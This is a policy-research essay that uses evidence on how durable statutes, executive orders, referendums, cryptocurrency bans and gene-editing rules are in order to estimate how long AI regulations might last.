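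This is the opposite of what Maltzman and Shipan found for statutes. Thrower argues that a president who faces a hostile Congress issues more moderate orders, which give successors less to object to. A statute passed amid the same hostility is a bargain that neither side fully likes and both may want to reopen. The best time to adopt an AI rule may therefore depend on whether it is a statute or an executive order.

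*Executive Action That Lasts* (2024) extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, and found that about three-quarters of them had never been revoked. The average chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

Many of the surviving orders probably no longer served a purpose. In 1986 Reagan used a single order to revoke more than 360 obsolete or inactive ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Leaving out that 1986 order weakens Thrower's main results.

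An order can also keep its effect after a successor revokes it. In 2015 President Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armored vehicles, and the Defense Department destroyed most of it. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this made no practical difference to the distribution of equipment. Across the dataset, presidents revoked 21% of orders that moved, released or assigned government property or staff, and 30% of the others. By analogy, an order to publish the government's AI test results would have permanent effects, while an order to repeat the tests every year would work only as long as each new president kept it.

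*Persistent Unilateral Action* gives a reason to doubt that supporters of a rule should always turn an executive order into a statute. Presidents may act alone when the groups that want a policy are too weak to get it through Congress, and that weakness may also explain why successors revoke it. Statutes would then last longer partly because they had stronger supporters from the start. But an order can also strengthen its own supporters. For example, the Obama administration's lenient approach to cannabis enforcement survived the change to a president whose administration supposedly opposed it.

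### Narrow votes as a natural experiment

The same problem affects all these studies. Laws that pass usually have more support than laws that fail, so a law still in force after fifty years may have survived because it stayed popular. If it had failed the first vote, voters or legislators might have adopted it a few years later anyway.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied close referendums to separate the effect of a vote from the popularity of the policy. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, describes a dataset of more than 800 US state policies put to referendums since 1900 and decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which was normally 50%. Freitas-Groff traced whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

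The method, regression discontinuity, compares measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. Suppose one measure passes with 50.4% of the vote and another fails with 49.6%. The weather or a late advertisement could have decided either result. Across hundreds of such votes, the two groups should be similar, on average, in popularity, subject and campaign strength. The one systematic difference is that the first group became law. If the share of policies in force decades later jumps sharply at the passing threshold, passage must have caused the jump.

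A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Failed measures did most of their catching up in the first years and decades, and very little after that.

About 80% of the policies that voters approved were still in force a century later, but around 40% would have been in force by then even if they had lost. Winning the vote therefore raised the chance by about 40 percentage points. For someone deciding whether to campaign for an AI rule, that difference is more useful than the 80% figure. Defeats also last, since about 60% of measures that narrowly failed were still not law a century later.

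Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a measure adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force, while organizations that assess the value of policy campaigns have typically assumed about five. The higher estimate requires projecting the trend beyond the period in the data. Even the hundred-year figures come only from measures that voters decided in the first quarter of the twentieth century, and later measures might not last as long.

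Freitas-Groff found no difference in persistence between policies with large and small effects, whether judged subjectively or by official forecasts of their cost to the state. This suggests that the surviving policies didn't last just because they were too minor for anyone to bother repealing. The results were also similar across policy areas and political leanings. Removing policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. In a simulation, the effect after a century was about 25% lower for policies with more than 55% support, since many of them would have passed eventually.

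Defeats were less lasting in local votes on land conservation. Municipalities that narrowly rejected a conservation measure later passed an average of 0.28 more such measures than those that had narrowly approved one. Communities vote on these measures often, so supporters can easily try again.

### Why narrow decisions last

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that policies usually reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, and that interest then falls back towards its normal level. Few people then care enough to organize another campaign, even if a majority would now vote differently. Policies therefore stay in place, or remain unadopted, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want.

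On this account, the people who choose what to put to a vote have great influence. Freitas-Groff estimated that running a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points, assuming each attempt has the same effect. Tipping an existing close vote has a smaller effect, because supporters of a measure that narrowly fails often propose another.

There was no sign in the data that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built up their own support. This counts against policy feedback as the main reason laws last. So does the fact that most of the narrowly defeated measures stayed defeated, since a rule that never took effect cannot have created compliance jobs or beneficiaries. Feedback may still protect particular programs, such as Social Security.

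In finance, by contrast, fading public attention seems to leave rules more exposed, perhaps because banks keep paying attention after voters stop. AI rules have a similar permanent opponent in the leading developers, while many state referendums probably have none. Whether public inattention protects or exposes an AI rule would then depend on whether its supporters are also organized.

Persistence was somewhat weaker for policies that had received heavy news coverage before the election campaign, that directly affected many people, or that legislators could adjust by degrees. Tax measures and bills in Congress that failed at first often passed later in a weaker form. These differences were modest, but they suggest less persistence for AI rules.

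### How far the results apply to technology rules

Converting the main results to yearly rates shows how widely they vary:

| Rules studied | What counts as an end | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal programs in their first ten years | Termination or substantial change | 4–5% |
| Federal programs in their first ten years | Termination | 1% |
| Executive orders | Revocation in the next presidential term | 3% |
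| State measures that narrowly passed | No longer in force after a century | 0.2% |

The figure for executive orders is the 11% chance of revocation spread evenly over four years. The figure for state measures is the constant rate that would leave 80% of them in force after a hundred years. The rates in the table differ enough that some could be cited for an optimistic view and others for a pessimistic one, but they cover different periods and kinds of ending, so they cannot show that one legal form is safer than another.

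For technology rules, the referendum figure is probably too optimistic. AI gets heavy news coverage, and policies with more coverage tended to persist less in Freitas-Groff's data. AI rules are also easy to adjust in small steps, for example by raising a computing threshold. Bargaining over such details is closer to the tax measures and acts of Congress in the study than to a yes-or-no vote on a state ballot.

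Another problem is that a law can become obsolete while it is still in force. A state's rules on selling alcohol can work much as they did in 1930, but an AI rule written for today's models may cover nothing important in ten years. Freitas-Groff accepts this and gives transformative AI as a possible cause.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of comparable work on how long agency rules survive, since these rules contain much of the detail of technology regulation. Executive orders are the nearest substitute, but a poor one, because an agency rule normally takes much longer to repeal. The rate for statutes is also unsuitable, because an agency can change or repeal a rule without a vote in Congress.

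Evidence from other countries is also thin. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in referendums outside the United States, but the sample was much smaller and covered a shorter period. Survival studies of treaties include many more countries, but they measure how long agreements between governments last, not how long domestic rules do. Ragusa and Birkhead's results depend on features of Congress, such as two chambers that can block each other, so they may not apply to a parliament where one majority can repeal a law quickly. They are even less informative about China, where the party leadership can decide without waiting for an election.

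For a contested AI statute passed by Congress, the 4% to 5% yearly rate for federal programs is a better starting guess than the 0.2% rate for state measures. At that rate, the statute would have roughly a one-in-three to two-in-five chance of being substantially changed or terminated within ten years. Weakening amendments are a more likely threat than repeal. The risk should be highest when a united party that opposed the law returns to power after a long absence. No similar figure is available for agency rules or for statutes in most other countries.

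## Cryptocurrency: bans lifted, bans kept and rules that change with governments

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital tokens that people can send to one another without a bank, because a shared electronic ledger records who owns what. Governments have restricted them mostly through central banks and financial regulators, so these restrictions provide some evidence on agency rules, which survival studies have neglected. Somebody also compiled a list of cryptocurrency bans before knowing which would last.

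### Eight bans from 2018

The Law Library of Congress's *Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* (2018) covered 130 countries and listed eight with an absolute ban. It listed 15 more with an implicit ban, which usually stops banks from dealing in cryptocurrency but doesn't outlaw owning it. Three of the eight governments have since replaced their bans with licensing. At least two have kept theirs, and one of them has made its ban much stricter.

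| Country | Basis of the ban in 2018 | Label in 2021 | Latest known position | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Budget law | Absolute | Wider criminal ban since July 2025 | No |
| Bolivia | Central bank statement | Implicit | Central bank lifted the ban in June 2024 | Yes |
| Egypt | Central bank warning | Absolute | Banned in 2021 | Unclear |
| Iraq | Central bank statement | Absolute | Banned in 2021 | Unclear |
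| Morocco | Notice from the foreign exchange office | Absolute | Banned in November 2026, with a licensing bill in preparation | No |
| Nepal | Central bank notice | Absolute | Banned in 2021 | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Central bank order to banks | Implicit | Licensing under a 2026 statute | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Central bank payment regulation | Implicit | Licensing by several regulators | Yes |

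At least three of the eight bans (38%) were reversed, and at most six. The true number is probably closer to three, since legalizing cryptocurrency in Egypt, Iraq or Nepal would have attracted attention. Three reversals in about eight and a half years imply a hazard rate of roughly 5% a year, about five times the rate at which Congress ended federal programs outright. But eight cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since three reversals would be unsurprising if the true share were anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

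Other governments tightened their rules in the same period. The Law Library of Congress' *Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* (2021), an update of the survey, counted nine absolute bans and 42 implicit ones. Part of the increase since 2018 came from wider coverage. A partial reprint of the new table on the news site ProPakistani shows implicit bans in more than a dozen African countries that had no entry in 2018. But Bangladesh, China and Qatar had moved from implicit to absolute bans, while Colombia and Taiwan had dropped off the list.

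The labels are imprecise. The update moved Bolivia and Pakistan from "absolute" to "implicit", although Bolivia's central bank had issued a new ban a year earlier and Pakistan's central bank kept its ban until 2026. A researcher who relied on the labels would have dated both reversals several years too early.

### How three bans ended and two survived

Bolivia's ban ended on June 25, 2024, when the central bank's board voted to rescind its 2020 resolution, after the regional body that reviews controls on money laundering had suggested opening the market, according to the law firm Ferrere (2024). The bank's president said Bolivians were already trading about $10 million a month (Mendoza, *Bolivia Revokes Ban on Financial Entities’ Use of Crypto*, 2024). Recorded transactions then rose from $46.5 million in the first half of 2024 to $294 million in the first half of 2025 (Central Banking, *Crypto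 usage in Bolivia skyrockets by more than 500%*, 2025). Some of the increase is probably trade that people had previously hidden, so the figures don't show how much activity the ban prevented.

Pakistan needed a new law to loosen its cryptocurrency ban. The Virtual Assets Act of 2026 created an authority to license and supervise cryptocurrency businesses, according to Dawn's *Pakistan legalises virtual assets* (2026). The central bank then let banks open accounts for licensed companies, overriding its 2018 ban. Banks still may not hold or invest in digital assets themselves, according to Arab News' *Pakistan cenbank opens formal banking to licensed virtual asset service providers* (2026). A later government that wanted to restore the old ban would have to deal with a statute as well as a central bank order, so the loosening may be harder to undo than the ban was.

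In the United Arab Emirates, a 2017 central bank regulation banned all transactions in virtual currencies. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports that the country has introduced licensing since 2018 to attract the industry, with separate regulators for the federation and for individual emirates. In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, put the country on its "gray list" for closer monitoring. The authorities responded by warning unlicensed companies, and FATF removed the country from the list in February 2024.

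Algeria responded to the same pressure by widening its ban instead. Its 2018 budget law had already prohibited people from buying, selling, using or owning virtual currency. FATF put the country on the gray list in October 2024, and a law passed in July 2025 extended the ban to mining (running the computers that process transactions) and promotion. AlgeriaTech, a local technology site, presents the new law as partly a response to the listing. Offenders face up to a year in prison and fines of up to about $7,700, with harsher penalties where money laundering is involved. FATF's standards allow governments either to regulate cryptocurrency businesses or to prohibit them, so its reviews can push a government to act without determining which it chooses.

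Morocco's ban has lasted even though officials are preparing to replace it. Since November 2017 the foreign exchange office has treated cryptocurrency transactions as a breach of exchange regulations. In July 2026 the central bank said it was still finalizing a law, as Harbil reported in *BAM Confirms Progress on Crypto Law to Curb Morocco's Growing Underground Market* (2026). The bill had not reached Parliament by mid-November, according to The North Africa Post's *Crypto Inflows to Morocco Reach $14.6 Billion Despite Bitcoin Slump*. A ban can therefore outlive official support for it, because it stays in force by default during the years it takes to draft a replacement.

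### India, Nigeria and El Salvador

The 2018 list leaves out several of the best-known reversals. They show other routes by which rules end, though not how often rules end.

In April 2018 India's central bank ordered banks to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies, which cut exchanges off from their customers' money. Owning cryptocurrency remained legal. The exchanges and an industry association sued, and in March 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the order as disproportionate. The judges accepted that the central bank had the power to act, but found that it had not shown that dealing with exchanges had harmed any bank it regulated, and had not properly considered milder measures.

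The court annulled the order but did not replace it. ICIJ reports that a proposed cryptocurrency law stalled and that the government has never settled the legal status of digital currencies. India does tax cryptocurrency gains at 30% and requires cryptocurrency companies to register with its financial intelligence unit. A court can annul a rule for lack of evidence, and the legislature may then leave the question open for years.

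In February 2021, Nigeria's central bank reaffirmed a 2017 ban on cryptocurrency transactions through commercial banks, citing fraud and the stability of the national currency. President Bola Tinubu took office in May 2023 and replaced the bank's governor, and that December the bank reversed course and allowed accounts for licensed cryptocurrency companies. A 2025 statute then put cryptocurrencies under the securities regulator. As in Pakistan, an agency had imposed the restriction, and the rules that replaced it were eventually written into a statute.

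El Salvador reversed a rule that favored cryptocurrency. In 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and most businesses had to accept it. The government gave $30 in bitcoin to each citizen who signed up for its electronic wallet, but few people went on to use bitcoin in daily life. In 2025 the government ended the obligation on businesses as a condition of a $1.4 billion program from the International Monetary Fund. President Nayib Bukele, who had introduced the law, was still in office and continued to promote cryptocurrency in other ways. A government can abandon a rule without losing an election or changing its mind if an outsider offers enough in return. The law had also created few users who stood to lose from the change, so policy feedback did little to protect it.

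### Why China kept its ban

China has tightened its rules repeatedly. It barred banks from handling bitcoin in 2013. In 2017 it banned initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling new tokens, and closed domestic exchanges. In September 2021 the central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal.

China's reasons for the ban still apply. ICIJ lists financial risk, capital leaving the country and the electricity used in mining. China limits how much money its citizens can move abroad, and a currency that crosses borders without a bank weakens that control. Officials have also pursued the technology in forms they can supervise, including a digital yuan and a state-backed network for building blockchain applications, so they could keep the ban without giving up the technology.

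The means by which other bans ended were also mostly unavailable in China. No Chinese court could annul the policy, as a court in India had done, and no election could bring in a government that had promised to change it. Exchanges had largely moved abroad after 2017, so by 2021 few domestic companies could lobby for legalization. Police raided traders, and the authorities censored cryptocurrency content online.

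Even so, the payments company Triple-A estimated that at least 60 million people in China, about 4% of the population, owned cryptocurrency in 2023, as ICIJ reports. The ban is therefore far from fully effective, but the government may still consider it a success if it mainly wants to keep cryptocurrency out of banks and large companies.

### American rules and the presidency

Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments such as shares, policed the industry aggressively, mainly through lawsuits under laws much older than bitcoin. In 2022 its staff also issued guidance telling companies that held cryptocurrency for customers to record it as a liability on their own balance sheets, which discouraged banks from offering the service. In May 2024 both houses of Congress voted to cancel the guidance, but Biden vetoed the resolution.

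The SEC withdrew the guidance in January 2025, three days after President Trump took office. The following month it dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the largest American exchange. Majorities in both houses of Congress had failed to remove the guidance in 2024, but the agency could do so without a vote in Congress once its leadership changed. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes American cryptocurrency regulation as dependent on who controls the White House. Paul Atkins, Trump's choice to chair the SEC, had advised the industry.

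Congress made part of the new approach permanent in the GENIUS Act of 2025, which covers stablecoins, tokens whose value follows another asset such as the dollar. The act requires stablecoin issuers to hold sufficient reserves and follow rules against money laundering. The bill failed its first procedural vote in the Senate 48 to 49, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to Banking Dive. Democrats objected that the president and his family could profit from it. After further negotiations, the Senate passed it in June, and Trump signed it in July. One Democrat who voted for it, Elissa Slotkin, had received $10 million in support from a cryptocurrency political action committee, according to Fortune (2025).

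The industry's main goal was a broader bill, the Clarity Act. It would have split oversight of cryptocurrency between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with the CFTC receiving the larger share. The House passed a version in July 2025 with some Democratic votes, and two Senate committees approved versions in January and May 2026.

The bill then stalled over the president's business interests. NOTUS's *Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms* reports that two Democrats who had supported the bill in committee, Angela Alsobrooks and Ruben Gallego, would not vote for it on the floor without a firm ethics rule. In July, Republicans drafted provisions to stop elected officials from profiting from cryptocurrency, though skeptics saw large loopholes. By then the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had told his party to center its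 midterm campaign on Trump and alleged corruption, as Fortune (2026) reported, which made it awkward for Democrats to support the bill.

On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 against advancing the bill. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), a report hostile to the industry, notes that no Democrat voted in favor. Three Republicans opposed the bill because they feared it would reduce lending by community banks, and a fourth switched to no for procedural reasons. Even if every Republican had voted yes, the bill would have needed seven Democratic votes.

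Supporters of the bill wanted a statute because agency policy might not outlast the next administration. Opponents thought the bill would write lenient rules into law, where a later SEC could not remove them. Both sides assumed a statute would last, and the record of repeals suggests they were right. The 60-vote hurdle that stopped the bill would also have protected it from repeal. However, a statute would not have settled how vigorously the agencies enforced it. The SEC reversed much of its policy in 2025 by dropping lawsuits, and a future commission could do something similar under almost any law.

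The defeat left the SEC and the CFTC to make policy through rules under their existing powers. A formal rule would be harder to reverse than the 2022 guidance, unless the agencies finish it so late in Trump's term that a new Congress and president can cancel it under the Congressional Review Act.

### A single European law

The EU covered the whole industry with one law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA), which took full effect on December 30, 2024. Companies need a license to operate, stablecoin issuers must hold enough money in reserve, and anyone launching a token must publish a document explaining how it works and its risks. One purpose was to stop companies from choosing whichever of the 27 member countries had the weakest rules.

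MiCA has been fully in force for less than two years, so its survival is weak evidence that it will last. But no single national election could undo it, and companies that have paid for licenses have a reason to oppose letting unlicensed competitors in.

Critics complain that small startups may be unable to afford compliance and that stablecoin transfers across borders are hard to police. Such complaints usually lead to amendments. A future EU legislature could exempt small companies or relax the reserve requirement, which would leave MiCA in force but protect users less. In the United States, by contrast, policy could change after the next presidential election even if Congress passes nothing.

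### Weighing the explanations

Industry money is the most visible explanation in the United States. The industry spent more than $119 million backing friendly candidates in 2024, according to Long (2026), while Davis-Diver puts its spending on congressional races at $133 million. Davis-Diver adds that it had spent $206 million on the 2026 midterms by September, more than any other corporate interest. This money may have helped pass the GENIUS Act, but no Democrat voted for the Clarity Act. The industry usually backs candidates who are likely to win anyway, so the presence of many of them in Congress is weak evidence that its spending changed anything.

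Bank trade groups, which also had resources, fought a clause in the Clarity Act that they feared would draw deposits away from them, and the Republican defections show that their concerns carried weight. AI developers may find it easier to get rules loosened if no comparable industry loses from the change. Money does not explain the reversal in Bolivia either, where the known pressures were an outside review and an existing market.

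Ease of evasion does not explain well why some governments lifted their bans and others kept them, because evasion was common in both groups, as it was under the American export controls on encryption. Egypt, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia all had absolute bans in 2021. They received a combined $44.5 billion in cryptocurrency between July 2025 and June 2026, about a tenth of the total for the Middle East and North Africa, according to estimates by the analytics company Chainalysis in allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). Algeria accounted for $8.1 billion, nearly all of it after owning cryptocurrency became punishable by prison. Evasion can make a ban less useful, but a government may respond by punishing evasion more harshly instead of lifting the ban.

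This explanation may also not apply well to AI. People can trade bitcoin with just a phone, but training the most advanced AI models takes large data centers, which are much harder to hide. Limits on training would then be less exposed to this problem than limits on using downloadable models.

Financial need helps explain why several governments reconsidered their cryptocurrency policies, but it explains less about what they chose, because its effects differed between countries. Nigerians turned to cryptocurrency because of inflation and limited access to banks, which gave the authorities a large existing market to regulate. Moroccans use stablecoins to obtain dollars without the limits and paperwork of exchange controls, and the average international transfer is only about $3,000, as The North Africa Post reports. That demand gives officials a reason to license the trade, but it also threatens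 the controls the ban is meant to protect. El Salvador's need for a loan led it to retreat from bitcoin.

A rule's legal basis seems to affect mainly how quickly a government can change it. Of the eight bans from 2018, Algeria's was the clearest case of a statutory ban, and it survived and became stricter. Agencies had issued the three bans that ended, and a single board decision ended Bolivia's. But Morocco's ban has lasted nine years under an agency notice, and China's, one of the firmest in the world, rests on notices that the issuing agencies could withdraw at any time. A weak legal basis puts a rule at risk only when someone with the power to change it wants to do so, which has not happened in China.

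A combination of these explanations fits the cases better than any one of them. The bans that survived in Algeria, China and Morocco all help to protect controls on money leaving the country, which gives those governments a reason to keep them. Such controls cannot be the whole explanation, because Nigeria also restricted foreign exchange and still let its banks serve the industry. Nigeria's reversal came after a new president had replaced the head of the central bank, and the American reversal similarly followed a change at the SEC. Where agencies make the rules, a change in who runs them may matter as much as a change in the law.

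## Gene editing: loosened for crops, held for human embryos

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one cryptocurrency ban ended and another survived. Gene editing allows a closer comparison, because the same governments have made separate rules for different uses of one technique. Over the past decade, several have loosened their rules on edited crops, but no country has clearly legalized the birth of edited children, and China has made it a crime.

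Gene editing means changing an organism's DNA at a chosen place. The most widely used tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching DNA sequence, and the enzyme cuts it. When the cell repairs the cut, the gene may stop working or change. Older genetic modification usually added a gene from another species, with little control over where it landed. *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2021) cites an estimate that a CRISPR template costs about $65 to design, compared with $1,000 for other tools.

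An edited crop passes its new trait on through its seed. A treatment for a patient changes only some of that person's cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. An edit to an early embryo is called heritable, or germline, editing because it can reach every cell, including future eggs and sperm, and so pass to later generations.

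### Edited crops in the European Union

The EU's main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), from 2001, requires a risk assessment and an authorization before sale, followed by labeling and monitoring. The law exempts some forms of mutagenesis, which alters a plant's genes without adding foreign DNA, because breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations. France exempted mutagenesis in general. Confédération paysanne, a union of small farmers, and eight other associations challenged the French exemption, and a French court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the EU law.

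In July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that only older mutagenesis methods with a long safety record were exempt from EU rules on GMOs (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). The judges thought that newer methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, and noted that these methods produce new varieties far faster than the old ones. Exempting them would have conflicted with the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it.

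Stefan Jansson, a plant scientist who had grown an edited cabbage in a Swedish garden, told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018). A court can tighten a rule just by interpreting it. This one did so without annulling any EU law and without a vote in any legislature.

Parliament and the Council took almost eight years to change the result. According to the European Commission, the Council asked for a study in November 2019, and the Commission published it in April 2021 and proposed a regulation in July 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on June 17, 2026. It entered into force a month later, but edited plants remain under the GMO rules until it applies on July 17, 2028. The 2018 interpretation will have governed edited crops for almost ten years.

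The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories of edited plant. Plants in the first have a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding, and the law treats them like ordinary plants once the authorities have verified this. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GMO rules. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the first category, according to the fuller announcement reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Organic farmers still may not use edited plants. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that the reform also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms.

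A coalition of 30 farming and food organizations welcomed the regulation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reported that the member who steered it through Parliament presented it as a choice for competitiveness and food security, so fear of falling behind other countries played some part.

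Opponents have gone back to court. GMWatch, which campaigns against GMOs, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* on two cases published in September 2026, one from the Slovak government and one from German organic breeders and others. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, cited health worries and called the regulation a matter of business, according to Týden's *Fico* (2026). The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) argues that the new rules violate the precautionary principle and wants Austria, which voted against the regulation, to support the Slovak case.

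That argument succeeded in 2018, when the judges had to decide what an old law meant, but winning with it would be harder now. To annul the new law, the judges would have to find that Parliament and the Council had exceeded their powers, and EU courts usually give legislators wide discretion on technical questions. The regulation could also be delayed, because it cannot work until the Commission writes the detailed rules on how developers prove that a plant belongs in the lighter category.

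### England, the United States and Kenya

England loosened its rules through the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which exempts plants and animals from GMO rules if their genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding. A Conservative government passed the act, but developers could not market crops under it until ministers had written detailed regulations. The Labour government elected in July 2024 wrote them for plants, and they took effect in November 2025. The new ministers could have stopped the reform by doing nothing, so its survival is stronger evidence of durability than the survival of a law that was already working.

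The act's main weakness may be that it depends on relations with the EU. In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to work towards a food and plant-health deal under which Britain would follow many EU rules. This meant England might have to treat edited crops as GMOs again, though the EU's own reform has made the two systems more alike. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs' *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) places the EU regulation within the scope of the Windsor Framework, which keeps Northern Ireland under many EU rules on goods.

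In the United States, loosening by agency rule proved less durable. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, has regulated engineered plants since 1987 under its authority over plant pests. The rules covered most engineered plants of that time because they contained material from a plant pest, typically a bacterium used to carry the new gene into the plant. A gene-edited plant may contain no such material.

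*Order re Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) recounts how the agency tried to modernize these rules. The agency announced a review in 2004 and published a proposal in 2008, which drew more than 88,000 comments. It withdrew that proposal in 2015, published another in January 2017, and withdrew it within ten months. The third attempt became the SECURE rule of May 2020, which exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced and plant-trait combinations that the agency had already found to pose no pest risk.

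The National Family Farm Coalition and other groups sued, and in December 2024 the court annulled the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reports that the judge found the agency had acted arbitrarily and capriciously. The agency's earlier statements had given the plaintiffs an obvious argument. In 2017 it had written that checking plants only for pest risk could not identify all the risks, and had proposed using its separate powers over harmful weeds, but the 2020 rule left those powers out. The rule lasted four and a half years, after the agency had spent 16 years replacing its old rules.

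The annulment had less effect in practice than in law. APHIS (2024) announced that clearances it had issued under the SECURE rule remained valid. The agency restarted its older procedures between January and March 2025 (APHIS, *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). One of these lets developers ask whether the rules cover their plant. Before 2020, the agency had used it to tell the makers of several edited plants, including a slow-browning mushroom, that they needed no permit. The older system was still running in August 2026, when the department's own research service was seeking deregulation of an early-blooming plum (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition to Deregulate Early Juvenile Blooming and Near-Continuous*).

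Kenya's dispute was about genetically modified food in general. Its cabinet banned imports in 2012 and lifted the ban in October 2022, during a severe drought. Opponents, including the Kenyan Peasants League, sued, and the courts suspended the cabinet's decision to lift the ban. A judge dismissed one of the challenges in 2023, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the cabinet's decision again until it could hear the case.

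Organizations of small farmers went to court in France, the United States and Kenya, and won at least temporarily each time. Groups that lack the votes to stop a looser rule can still delay or undo it if they have the right to sue. Groups hurt by looser AI rules could do the same, especially where an agency has changed its position without explaining why.

### What has held for embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese ministry rules from 2003 already forbade this but carried no specific criminal penalty, and in 2019 a court convicted He of practicing medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then amended its criminal code, and since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years.

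The American restriction is a rider, a clause that Congress attaches to a spending bill. Normally a company that wants to test a treatment on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Since December 2015 the rider has barred the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. The law treats the application as never received, so the 30-day wait never begins. The rider does not outlaw privately funded laboratory research.

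This clause expires with every budget, but it has outlasted the SECURE rule, which had no expiry date. Congress usually writes a spending bill by starting from the previous year's text, so a rider stays in by default, and trying to remove it can start a fight. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks. A similar rider barring federal funding for research that destroys embryos dates from 1996. An expiry date seems to matter less when renewal is part of a bill Congress has to pass anyway.

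Still, about ten renewals are limited evidence, because even a rule with a 10% chance of ending each year has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

The main international rule in Europe is the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. Article 13 forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. About 30 countries have ratified the treaty. Britain never signed it, partly because it found the limits on embryo research too strict. Germany didn't sign either, partly because it found other safeguards too weak. In 2022 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed Article 13 and clarified it without changing its text.

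British law reaches a similar result through a 1990 licensing statute, which Parliament revised in 2008. Clinics may implant only embryos with unaltered nuclear DNA. Parliament made one exception in 2015, for mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. The technique replaces faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

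| Rule | Legal form | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU controls on edited crops, 2018 | Court interpretation of a statute | New regulation loosens them from July 2028 |
| England's looser crop rules, 2023 | Statute | In use for plants since November 2025 |
| US SECURE rule, 2020 | Agency rule | Court annulled it in December 2024 |
| Kenya's lifting of its GMO ban, 2022 | Cabinet decision | Court suspended it in March 2025 |
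| US block on edited embryos, 2015 | Yearly budget rider | Renewed each year |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | Treaty | Article 13 unchanged |
| British limits on embryos, 1990 | Statute | Held, with one exception since 2015 |
| Chinese ban on edited embryos, 2003 | Ministry rules, then criminal law | Tightened in 2021 |

Legal form explains little of this contrast between crops and embryos. The embryo rules include a treaty and a budget clause that has to be renewed every year, and both have lasted.

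### Signs of erosion

South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for heritable editing, and critics read those conditions as permission. Lawyers disagree about whether the country's National Health Act already forbids such editing. If it does, the guidelines cannot make the editing legal, but they would still show that official opinion had begun to change.

In 2025 the American startup Preventive announced about $30 million in private funding for research on embryo editing. Its backers included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Another startup, Manhattan Genomics, formed the same year. Both companies said their first task was to establish whether the technique could be safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at places where the law might allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates.

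O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tested whether gene research moves to permissive countries. They compared 3,596 clinical gene therapy trials in 63 countries with the strictness of each country's rules, rated on a four-point scale. Before 2012, each extra point of strictness was associated with about two fewer trials a year. After CRISPR arrived, the difference grew to about five, but this increase is only weakly significant. The scale also measures rules on laboratory research with embryos, while the trials treated patients. The study also covered 185,492 researchers who changed institutions. Strict countries were better at attracting researchers from abroad, probably because their universities were richer and more prestigious, but this advantage shrank after 2012.

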